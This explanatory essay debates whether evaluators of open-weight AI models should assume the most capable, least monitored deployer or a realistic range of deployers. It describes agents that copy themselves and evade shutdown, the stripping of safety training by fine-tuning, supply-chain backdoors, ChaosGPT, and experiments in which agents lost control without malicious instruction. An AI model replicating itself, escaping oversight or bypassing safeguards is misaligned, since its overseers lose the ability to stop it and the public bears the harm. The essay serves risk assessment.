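# Worst-Case and Realistic Deployer Assumptions in Judging the Autonomy Risks of Open-Weight AI Models

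## What evaluators of downloadable models have to assume

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have published open-weight models. Developers seldom publish the training data and code as well, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses "open-weight" instead of the looser "open source". The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests to the model over the internet.

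Before a company releases a powerful model, evaluators from the company, a government institute or an independent laboratory test it for dangerous abilities. They also test whether an AI agent, which is a model connected to software tools and able to carry out a task in many steps, could do serious harm without anyone directing it to. The answer depends partly on the model and partly on the deployer, the person or organisation that runs the model and decides its tools, goals, computing power and supervision. Evaluators can look up many of these decisions for a hosted model, but they have to make assumptions about the strangers who will later deploy an open-weight model.

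### What a developer gives up on release

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, close the accounts of those who break its rules, filter out dangerous requests, and replace the model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI had to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading from the repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

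A released model also cannot be reliably recalled. Removing it from a repository stops many casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, determined ones will find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Licences do not reliably prevent prohibited uses either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence explicitly forbade it.

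Developers also lose control over how their models are modified. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early result in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing power. That model is long out of date, but according to Casper and colleagues, enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, and protective techniques can only make this harder. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, a change that standard tests often miss.

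Companies that publish weights accept these assumptions. Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and concludes that a company must consider both the model and the ecosystem around it.

### Autonomy threat models

An autonomy threat model explains how an AI system acting on its own could cause serious harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one called rogue replication, in which an agent acquires the ability to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Its copies keep running after the original task has ended, without anyone authorising or overseeing them.

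Much of the published work on open weights concerns human misuse, where the danger depends on a person who wants to use the model to do something like build a pathogen or break into a network. In an autonomy threat model, the danger can exist without any ill-intentioned person. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) attributes loss of control to malfunction. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. The malfunction can be misalignment, where the system's goals depart from what people intended, or an ordinary software failure. There are also mixed cases, in which someone builds or instructs an agent to escape human control and the agent then does the damage unaided.

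According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Whoever deploys a downloaded model creates that environment, and can also change the model's propensity by fine-tuning it or rewriting its instructions. Stix and colleagues define a capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with ample resources and skilful prompting, and a propensity as what it tends to do in real deployment. An evaluator can therefore measure a model's capabilities without knowing who will run it, but can determine its propensity only once someone has specified the deployment.

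Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of the risks they examine in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They do so because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes this risk worse than hosted release would. Yet they also describe the environments of downloaded models as more variable and more permissive. Much of the evidence would have to come from what happens to models after release, which they concede developers cannot see.

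### The starting position

An agent's starting position is the access, tools, money, computing power and supervision it has when it begins to act. Stix and colleagues distinguish two elements of it, affordances (the resources and opportunities in the agent's surroundings) and permissions (what the agent has authority to do with them). For example, an agent may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site. Access to cloud account creation and credential management is more serious because it lets an agent allocate itself further resources.

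| Part of the starting position | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and internet access | Provider offers some, customer connects others within the provider's rules | Deployer decides |
| Credentials and money | Customer supplies them, provider can suspend the account | Deployer decides |
| Computing power | Provider owns it and caps use | Deployer buys or rents it |
| Goals | Customer sets tasks under the provider's standing instructions | Deployer decides |
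| Supervision | Provider's logs and filters, plus the customer's own checks | Only what the deployer adds |
| Further training | Provider alone, or a service that the provider can screen | Deployer decides |

Customers of a hosted model write the tasks and hand over passwords, but every request passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can log it, refuse it or cut it off. With downloaded weights, no provider has this control. The difference matters especially for autonomous replication, in which an agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. An agent running on a hosted model would first have to get the weights out of a guarded data centre, while one running on a published model can download them from a public page.

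### What "worst case" can mean

Evaluators who speak of the worst case may mean the worst deployer, the worst version of the model or the most permissive environment. Each can occur without the others, so a test built around one can miss the rest.

The worst deployer is a person or group with the most skill and money and the least oversight. One of the two positions in the dispute, the worst-case default, is to judge every model as if such a deployer were running it.

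The worst version of the model depends only on its weights. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI looked for that version by training the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to assess "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists deliberate retraining for harm among the tests to run before a release. All of this work concerns human misuse. A high score on such a test shows how much an altered model could help an attacker, but not whether the model would do anything harmful unprompted.

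Deployers can create a permissive environment without malicious intent or changes to a model's weights. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments that varied the pressure on an agent to reach its goal, the state of its constraints, and whether an unsafe action was available. Loss of control rose from 0% to 55% of runs when weakened constraints were combined with an available unsafe action, and pressure only added to the effect. The researchers then tested five models under that combination on ten kinds of task, five times each. Without any malicious instruction, the rate of loss of control ranged from 30% for HY4 to 92% for Minimax. The tasks included rolling back a production system and recovering a cloud service, so these figures do not measure escape or replication. Nor do they measure how often real deployers create such conditions, because the researchers deliberately tested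 conditions they had identified as hazardous.

### Skill, supervision and intent

The worst-case default assumes both a capable deployer and no monitoring, but the two need not go together. A national laboratory with thousands of processors and expert staff may still log every action its agents take, while a student with one graphics card may keep no logs.

Existing ways of classifying deployers tend to cover skill and resources but not supervision. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a potential attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. None of these measures how closely the person watches the model. That is reasonable for misuse, Zhang's subject, because nobody expects a criminal to supervise the tool for the public's benefit, but supervision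 is one of the main variables in autonomy risk. Tse and colleagues also rank actors by skill and resources, from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to well-resourced actors. They add that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download. This matters as much for autonomy as for misuse, because a deployer with no particular skill may be running something close to the worst version of the model.

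Deployers' intent also varies separately. A malicious deployer wants to cause harm and may set an agent loose on purpose, while a careless one wants work done and neglects precautions. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a program that runs AI agents with access to the user's own tools and accounts, lists the usual lapses: exposed services, weak authentication, insecure default settings, leaked passwords and poor isolation from the rest of the system. Both companies and private users make these mistakes, and an agent embedded in a firm's daily operations is harder to contain when something goes wrong. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses the same program to illustrate how deployment choices can account for much of the risk from an agent with permanently open message channels, long-lived memory and many tools.

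An experimenting deployer removes the limits deliberately, out of curiosity or on principle, and means no harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that people might remove restrictions from AI systems for ethical reasons as they grow more emotionally attached to them. Such a deployer could give an agent much the same starting position as a malicious one would.

### One model, three deployers

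Suppose that testers examine a new open-weight model before its release. Given a funded cloud account, an internet connection and a few days, it can rent a server and start a working copy of itself in 3 attempts out of 10, but only when someone tells it to. Left to ordinary work, it tries this unprompted on about one day in a thousand. Without money or a connection it cannot do it at all. (The model and its figures are invented.)

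A hospital installs an open-weight model on its own servers to summarise discharge letters. The software can read records and write drafts but cannot connect to outside networks, and a clinician checks every summary. A hospital is a critical setting, and a wrong summary could injure a patient, but that is a reliability problem rather than an autonomy risk. An evaluator who assumes the model will be used this way will readily pass it on autonomy risk.

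A hobbyist connects the same weights to an email address, a payment card and a rented machine, tells the agent to earn some money, and leaves it running for six weeks. Nobody has altered the model or means any harm. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of trying to copy itself, the chance over 42 days is about 4%. If a thousand people do the same, the evaluator should expect about 40 agents to try, and perhaps a dozen to succeed if the 3-in-10 rate held. The verdict then depends on how many such hobbyists there are, how soon they check on their agents, and what a stray copy could do before its money ran out. An evaluator might ask for better safety training or safer default settings and then approve the release.

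In the worst case, a well-funded group removes the safeguards, trains the model to persist and to hide, and supplies money, hundreds of processors and no means of shutdown. Safety training would hardly delay such a group. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells competing hosted models, and its evidence concerns human misuse, in this case cyberattacks. It shows that a model will comply with a person, not that it will act alone. Even so, an evaluator who assumes this group cannot rely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, because the group's training will change it. The evaluator can then consider only whether the model has the ability, and the model fails because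 it does.

The same test results can thus support approval, conditional approval or refusal. Zhang complains that risk assessments routinely leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that evaluators write them down before testing, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. That would make the verdicts comparable, but evaluators would still have to decide which deployer to assume.

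Defenders of the worst-case default argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model as if the most capable and least monitored deployer were running it, because that deployer can get the weights once they are released and nobody can take them back. Their opponents argue that evaluators should estimate the realistic range of deployers and count each group in proportion to its size, because a verdict based on the most extreme user is a poor guide to the harm a release will probably do.

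## The case for assuming the most capable, least monitored deployer

### Release cannot be undone

A developer that holds back a safe model can still publish it later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model once published. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional for this reason. Microsoft (2026) also concedes, in a letter recommending open weights, that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

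Too much caution and too much optimism therefore cause different losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would bring benefits of $1 million a month, that testers see a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would eventually do $200 million of damage, and that three more months of testing would reveal it. Waiting costs $3 million and avoids an expected loss of $10 million, so the developer should wait. If the developer instead hosted the model and could withdraw it after the first $5 million of damage, the same flaw at the same odds would carry an expected loss of only $250,000, so the developer should release at once.

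As Zhang points out, because release is irreversible, everything depends on the judgment made beforehand, and the tests behind that judgment are limited. He cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. That concern is about human misuse, but it is just as hard to prove that a model poses no autonomy risk. If tests of a hosted model miss something, its provider can still monitor and patch the model. Defenders of the worst-case default conclude that evaluators of an open-weight model should assume the worst from the start, because they cannot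 undo the release.

The strength of the argument from irreversibility depends on what is permanent. Copies of the weights may last indefinitely, but the danger from them may fade as defences improve and people move to newer models. Caution also causes some permanent losses. A hospital that could have used the model does not get the lost months back, and a rival may publish something similar in the meantime. Irreversibility supports slower release as much as it supports any assumption about deployers. Z.AI, for example, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer watch or intervene, so the argument supports assuming an unmonitored deployer but gives little reason to assume an expert one.

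### Many deployers and one disaster

Even if each deployer is very unlikely to cause a disaster, the chance that at least one does can be high when there are many of them. If N people deploy a model independently and each has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that none does is (1-p)^N, so the probability of at least one disaster is 1-(1-p)^N. With 100,000 deployers, this is about 63% if p is 1 in 100,000 and about 9.5% if p is 1 in 1,000,000.

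Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same reasoning over time to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people held a technology that could end it. He treats p as an annual chance and multiplies the exponent by the number of years. The chance of disaster then reaches 50% after roughly 0.7/(Np) years. For the 100,000 deployers with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000,000 each, that is seven years. Sotos is writing about people with engineered microbes, though he allows that the actors could include machines. His p covers every reason someone might set off the disaster, including folly, ineptitude and a design without a fail-safe, so it does not depend on malice.

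Some deployers are also more dangerous than others. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence (2021)*, which builds on Sotos's model, counts an actor with k times the baseline chance of causing a disaster as k actors. If 100 of the 100,000 deployers are a thousand times as dangerous as the rest, they count as another 100,000, and the 9.5% risk rises to about 18%. Those 100 deployers then account for half of the risk. In the extreme case, if one deployer is certain to cause a disaster, everyone else's caution makes no difference.

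The formula holds only if failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of a single model because they share the same weights and so the same flaws. Tse and colleagues warn of correlated and cascading failures when a large share of applications are built on a few base models. The table shows how much the result depends on independence. In every row except the second, the average chance per deployer is 1 in 100,000.

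| Failures among 100,000 deployers | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1 in 100,000 each | 63% | 1 |
| Independent, 1 in 1,000,000 each | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| One deployer certain to fail, the rest safe | 100% | 1 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw that gives everyone a 1 in 1,000 chance, otherwise safe | 1% | 1 (about 100 if the flaw exists) |
| All fail together or not at all | 0.001% | 1 (100,000 if it happens) |

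If failures are correlated because every copy of the model shares a flaw, disaster is far less likely than the simple formula suggests, which weakens the claim that somebody is bound to fail. But a disaster would then happen in about a hundred places at once, which may be more than anyone can respond to. Correlation is also a reason to focus on the model itself, because a shared flaw will appear among ordinary users without any expert having to introduce it.

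N is also hard to know. Sotos counts only people who have everything they need to cause the disaster, from making the weapon to delivering it. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be money, an internet connection and nobody able to stop it in time. A hospital running a model offline adds nothing to N, so download counts are a poor estimate of it. An evaluator using the formula therefore needs to estimate who will deploy the model and how, which is what opponents of the worst-case default ask for. Defenders of the default can reply that nobody has such an estimate before release, and that when Np could easily exceed 1, it is prudent to assume at least one failure. But most people in a group of 100,000 have ordinary skills, so the larger the N this argument relies on, the more it is about carelessness.

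### Rare and very large harms

Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so a remote possibility can outweigh all the usual outcomes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies this calculation to RHIC, a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety bound that physicists had offered allowed a chance of destruction as high as 1 in 50 million over ten years, which meant up to 120 expected deaths in a world of about 6 billion people. The bound was a ceiling, not an estimate of the true risk, but few authorities would approve an ordinary experiment on the assurance that it would kill no more than 120 people.

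Harms are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. Suppose that each time the size of a harm doubles, its frequency halves. Harms of between $1 billion and $2 billion then contribute as much to the expected total as harms of between $1,000 and $2,000, and each doubling in size between those ranges contributes the same amount. Only the largest physically possible harm limits the average.

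An evaluator who looks at typical use will miss most of this damage. Imagine 100,000 deployments, of which 99 cause $10,000 of damage each, one causes $1 billion, and the rest cause none. The average is about $10,010 per deployment. If the evaluator studies 1,000 deployments chosen at random, the sample has a 99% chance of missing the billion-dollar case, and the estimate will probably be near $10, too low by a factor of a thousand. A sample of 10,000 would still miss that case 90% of the time. Defenders of the worst-case default therefore prefer to examine the extreme deployment directly instead of relying on a random sample to include it.

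The claim that autonomy harms are heavy-tailed is conjecture, since nobody has a record of them from which to estimate a distribution. It is plausible because an agent that copies itself, and whose copies do the same, multiplies its effects, and processes that multiply tend to produce a few enormous outcomes among many small ones. Shortages of money, computing power or unguarded machines would limit that growth. If the largest harms also come from unusual deployers rather than an unlucky combination of ordinary ones, heavy tails are one of the better reasons for assuming a highly capable deployer, since someone with hundreds of processors and a model trained to hide can probably start something larger than a hobbyist can. However, an evaluator who counts every imaginable extreme harm will find that the risk outweighs any benefit, and critics object that no model could pass such a test.

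### Modified models that anyone can download

Most people who download a model could not remove its safeguards, and many would see no reason to, but the few experts who could remove them can also publish their work for others to use. Tse and colleagues think this interaction between skilled and unskilled users matters more than either group alone. Because a single release reaches everyone at once, with no way to exclude anyone, they suggest that developers set the capability level that counts as dangerous lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

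People already publish many open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to safety researchers, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" turns up some 7,000 of them. Defences added after training have done little to prevent this. According to Casper, the best of these defences withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. *Open Questions On Open Weights* concludes more generally that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model against misuse or loss of control.

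Users may also run a published modification without knowing it. Open-weight models often pass through many parties in several countries before someone uses them. Casper and colleagues note that a single participant in such a supply chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. A firm could therefore, in good faith, install a modified agent that the model's original developer never tested.

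The evidence supports concern about misuse better than concern about autonomy. An uncensored model refuses fewer requests, which makes it more useful to a criminal, but the count of 7,000 is not evidence that these models are more likely to copy themselves or resist shutdown. For that, somebody would have to train a model to persist and then release it, and ordinary users would have to be able to run it. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Where those conditions are met, an expert has to train the model only once, and the person who then runs the agent may be a hobbyist following instructions. The evaluator should therefore assume the worst version of the model in the hands of an ordinary, careless deployer.

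### Abilities that emerge after release

Evaluators can use only the techniques that exist when they test. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of about 1,000 worked examples of such reasoning that a developer could use to cheaply fine-tune an older model like Llama into a reasoning model. Meta's testers could not have measured the result before release, and Meta could not recall the weights once the method appeared.

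Something similar could happen with autonomous replication. If developers of newer models work out how to train an agent to manage servers and recover from its own mistakes over several weeks, others may apply their methods to weights that evaluators judged harmless a year earlier. Better agent software could have the same effect without any training. Testing a model by malicious fine-tuning before release cannot rule this out, because testers have only the methods available at the time. Some defenders of the worst-case default argue that a developer that publishes weights gives away every capability that anyone later learns to get out of them. They therefore propose judging open-weight models by their underlying potential, using either the amount of computing power that went into training or perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

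Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever training methods, tools or agent abilities change materially. If a hosted model gets a bad result, its provider can restrict it. The publisher of an open-weight model can run the same tests but can only warn people about a bad result.

The Llama example is not very alarming, because by February 2025 DeepSeek had already published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that cost much less to run, and hardly anyone had a reason to upgrade Llama. Methods discovered after a model's release add danger only if they make it more capable than the models people can get elsewhere, or more capable than defenders have prepared for. The example also concerns reasoning, and a thousand training examples might not be enough to teach an old model to replicate itself. Of the arguments for the worst-case default, the one from later discoveries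 most strongly supports assuming a highly capable deployer, because the evaluator has to allow for someone with better methods than any laboratory had at release. But s1 was public, and using a published method takes much less skill than inventing it.

### The least cautious decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take a certain action alone. Each person estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so whether anyone acts depends on the highest one. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who mistakenly thinks it is beneficial.

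Their model uses the at-least-one formula, with p as the chance that one person misjudges the step. Suppose the step's true value is -1, and each person's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person then wrongly judges the step to be beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. None of them is reckless by temperament, and their errors are as often pessimistic as optimistic.

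One of the historical cases Bostrom and colleagues give is that of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin needed no special skill to cause the damage that followed, because the rabbits multiplied on their own and devastated large areas of farmland.

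Developers first decide whether to publish an open-weight model, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each relies on its own judgment, with no shared standards to guide it. If ten companies have comparable models and nine hold theirs back, the tenth still determines whether such a model becomes public. Deployers then decide how much freedom to give an agent. Even if a thousand of them think it unwise to leave an agent running unsupervised with a payment card, the outcome depends on the one deployer who thinks it will be fine.

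Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People in such a group can share what they know, or each can demand a wider margin before acting. In one version of their model, each person should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 in a group of two, or more than 1 in a group of four. They can also defer to a collective decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on rules. Anonymous downloaders cannot easily coordinate or even find out how many of them there are. Defenders of the worst-case default therefore want the evaluator to apply the caution before the weights are released, when it can still act for everybody.

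Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their model requires independent errors and a shared idea of the common good. It also matters only if one person's action is enough to affect everyone, which rules out a stray agent that runs out of money in a day. They concede, too, that people acting against the majority have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* extends this point with examples such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people who want restraint should point to specific harms instead of a general suspicion of acting alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the theory is correct but often unimportant, because institutions catch the mistakes. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does no damage, since the drug goes through years of trials before it reaches patients. He expects the curse to matter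 most with tail risks, weak regulation and new technologies, and says all three apply to future AI.

A deployer of downloaded weights has no equivalent of the drug trial, so the curse is a serious argument here, although it concerns judgment and not ability. The person who decides is the one who most underestimates the danger, and there is no reason to expect that person to be an expert, since experts may, if anything, make smaller errors.

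### Operators who take no precautions

Most research on loss of control assumes that the operator wants to stay in control. It typically assumes a developer who is willing to check an agent's actions with a second model, send suspicious ones to a person for review, and stop the agent if necessary. Researchers then ask how much of this oversight is enough and which tests would give early warning. Once the weights are openly released, there is no guarantee that anyone will take these measures, so a safety argument that relies on them no longer holds.

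A race between governments or companies could also weaken precautions, and that possibility has received more attention. But competitors would probably have the money and the motive to keep some safeguards, if only because an escaped agent is of no use to its owner. Someone who builds an agent at home from a downloaded model may lack both. Defenders of the worst-case default therefore dispute the view that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading laboratories.

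Supporters of this assumption also point to ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous developer created it using AutoGPT, an early program for running AI agents, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It achieved none of these goals. A person supplied the harmful goals, and OpenAI could have cut off access because AutoGPT then relied on its hosted models, but the episode is still evidence of what deployers will try. Some people conclude from such episodes that for any possible use of an AI agent, however destructive, at least one person will be willing to try it.

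Control researchers can reasonably reply that their methods are for developers who want to use them, and that this doesn't mean they expect everyone to be careful. They can add that it is better for the strongest developers to have well-controlled models even if others do not, because those models could help find and stop agents that escape from careless deployers. How reassuring this is depends on whether the defenders' models stay well ahead and whether anyone uses them for that purpose.

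An operator's absence does no harm if the agent behaves well or is too weak to cause damage, as ChaosGPT was. But the agents in *The Missing Boundary* misbehaved without a skilled adversary directing them. An evaluator who accepts the argument about absent precautions should therefore begin with the unaltered model, give it money and an open internet connection, and leave it alone for several weeks.

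## The case for assuming a realistic range of deployers

An evaluator who consistently assumes a worst-case deployer has to keep giving that deployer more resources, starting with money and an open connection, then further training, then methods that nobody had when the developer released the model. Opponents of this assumption object that at some point the evaluator stops learning anything about the model.

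### A test that every model fails

Suppose that a model's ability to act unaided scores c on a scale from 0 to 100, that the deployer adds a through training, software, money and skill, and that an agent becomes dangerous once c + a reaches 100. The table gives the results for three models. (The scale and the figures are invented.)

| What the deployer adds | Model scoring 20 | Model scoring 50 | Model scoring 80 |
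|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30, pass | 60, pass | 90, pass |
| 30 | 50, pass | 80, pass | 110, fail |
| 60 | 80, pass | 110, fail | 140, fail |
| No limit | Fail | Fail | Fail |

With no limit on a, the deployer can make up any shortfall, so all three models fail. A model that scored 0 would fail too. Failing is therefore no evidence that a model is dangerous. If 1 model in 20 is dangerous, a model that has failed this test still has a 1 in 20 chance of being dangerous. An evaluator can fix the test by capping the deployer's contribution at A, so that a model fails only if c is at least 100 - A. But choosing A requires a judgment about real deployers, and the worst-case default was appealing because it seemed not to require one.

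The top row is just as uninformative, because every model passes. Counting deployers avoids both problems. Suppose that of 100,000 deployers, 90,000 add 10, 9,900 add 30 and 100 add 60. Then no deployer can make the weakest model dangerous, 100 can make the middle one dangerous, and 10,000 can make the strongest one dangerous.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a version of this criticism in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay mainly about human misuse. They argue that developers' red teams, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, cannot settle whether people could misuse it, because "the answer is always yes". One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email itself may be ordinary, and the model that writes it never receives the page, so the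 only way to prevent this use is to make the model refuse to write emails. They conclude that questions about safety make little sense without a specified context, and recommend that red teams look for new abilities that defenders need to prepare for.

They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures without a malicious user. An agent that copies itself unprompted does so partly because of how its developer trained it, and better training might stop it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

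A better answer for defenders of the worst-case default is that the sum c + a is the wrong formula for much of what a deployer supplies. Training can make up for ability that a model lacks, but money and an open connection only give an agent the opportunity to use the ability it has. If danger depends on whichever is smaller, ability or opportunity, the evaluator can assume unlimited opportunity and the result is c, which differs from model to model. The charge is therefore weak against a worst case in which the deployer only supplies money and leaves the agent unsupervised, though it remains strong against one in which the deployer supplies ability.

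In practice, people who propose worst-case rules do set limits. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an "upper envelope", which is what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. They expect some models to pass, since they would allow full release wherever even maliciously modified versions pose an acceptable risk. But they assume this actor has money and computing power comparable to those of a developer's own team. Such a group could probably build a similar model itself, so the limit is loose.

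### A deployer who may hardly exist

The worst-case default also combines two traits, great capability and no supervision, and opponents doubt that many deployers have both. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 deployers are highly capable and that 5% leave their agents entirely unwatched. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, or 50 deployers. That is correct only if the traits are independent, meaning that capable deployers are as likely as anyone else to keep no watch. The general rule is:

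P(capable and unwatched) = P(capable) × P(unwatched, given capable)

If 0.5% of the 1,000 capable deployers don't monitor their models, 5 people have both traits, but if 40% don't, 400 people do. The original percentages are compatible with any number from 0 to 1,000, so an evaluator who knows only how rare each trait is can say very little about how many people have both.

Among organisations the correlation is probably negative, because running a large model costs a lot and whoever pays for it usually wants to know what it is doing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system authority in stages, after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted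 it with anything critical. This is a fair description of a cautious company, but not of a hobbyist, who can give an agent access to a bank account on the first day.

Hobbyists, however, may be unable to afford to run the most capable models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made this point in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026). Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos but restricted it to a few partners because of its strong hacking abilities, and some commentators feared an open-weight equivalent. Lambert guessed that running one would take around 100 H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) and cost about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could pay for that than could download the weights, so in his view the release would help the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

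Lambert offers these figures as rough estimates and is writing about people who carry out cyberattacks, but the same costs would also limit an agent acting alone. At $10,000 a day, running such a model for six weeks would cost $420,000, and an escaped copy would have to find comparable hardware to keep running independently. Lambert allows that there may be a level of hacking ability above which open release becomes "morally grey". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (October 2026), he largely stood by his wider optimism but admitted to being nervous about it.

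This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that tasks needing a world-class computing cluster today often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In September 2026 the programmer jyn, in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, estimated that GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper relative of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, would run on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. Within about a week of its release, another group had published a version that no longer refused requests. jyn is concerned about people hacking, but a dedicated hobbyist could also afford to leave an agent running on such a machine. Someone who cannot afford the hardware can rent access from a company that hosts open-weight models, though that company can cut the agent off.

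Some skilled groups, such as intelligence services and criminal gangs, are also secretive. Outsiders cannot watch them, but they have good reason to watch their own agents, since an agent that acted outside its instructions could expose them or spoil an operation. The supervision that matters for autonomy risk is someone's ability to see what an agent is doing and stop it. A gang hiding from the police may manage this better than a student who leaves an agent running unattended. The most dangerous exception would be a skilled and wealthy person who wants an agent to operate without control. Such people may exist, but there is no reason to think they are common.

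The most capable groups may not need the weights either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a nation state can easily afford the high cost of training a leading model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar argument about controls on hosted models in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned Congress that nobody can revoke access to an open model. Krikorian replies that revocation works only on a company's own customers, and that the people in Amodei's threat model "were never customers". This is a reasonable point about determined attackers, but it doesn't apply well to careless deployers, because a hobbyist who leaves an agent running on a hosted model is a customer, and the provider can stop the agent.

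A novice who downloads an expert's modified model still needs the money and hardware to run it. If these requirements make the composite deployer rare, evaluators should worry more about carelessness with models that ordinary people can afford to run.

### What is lost when weights are withheld

A developer that withholds a model because of a few extreme deployers also withholds it from everyone else. Safety researchers are among those who lose most, because some of their work requires direct access to the weights. This includes much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can use released weights to check a developer's claims and to attack a model with the same tools that a real adversary would have. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if only a few companies have the most capable models, only their employees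 can do this work. Withholding the weights also directly limits research on autonomy risk, since researchers need them to study how further training changes an unattended agent.

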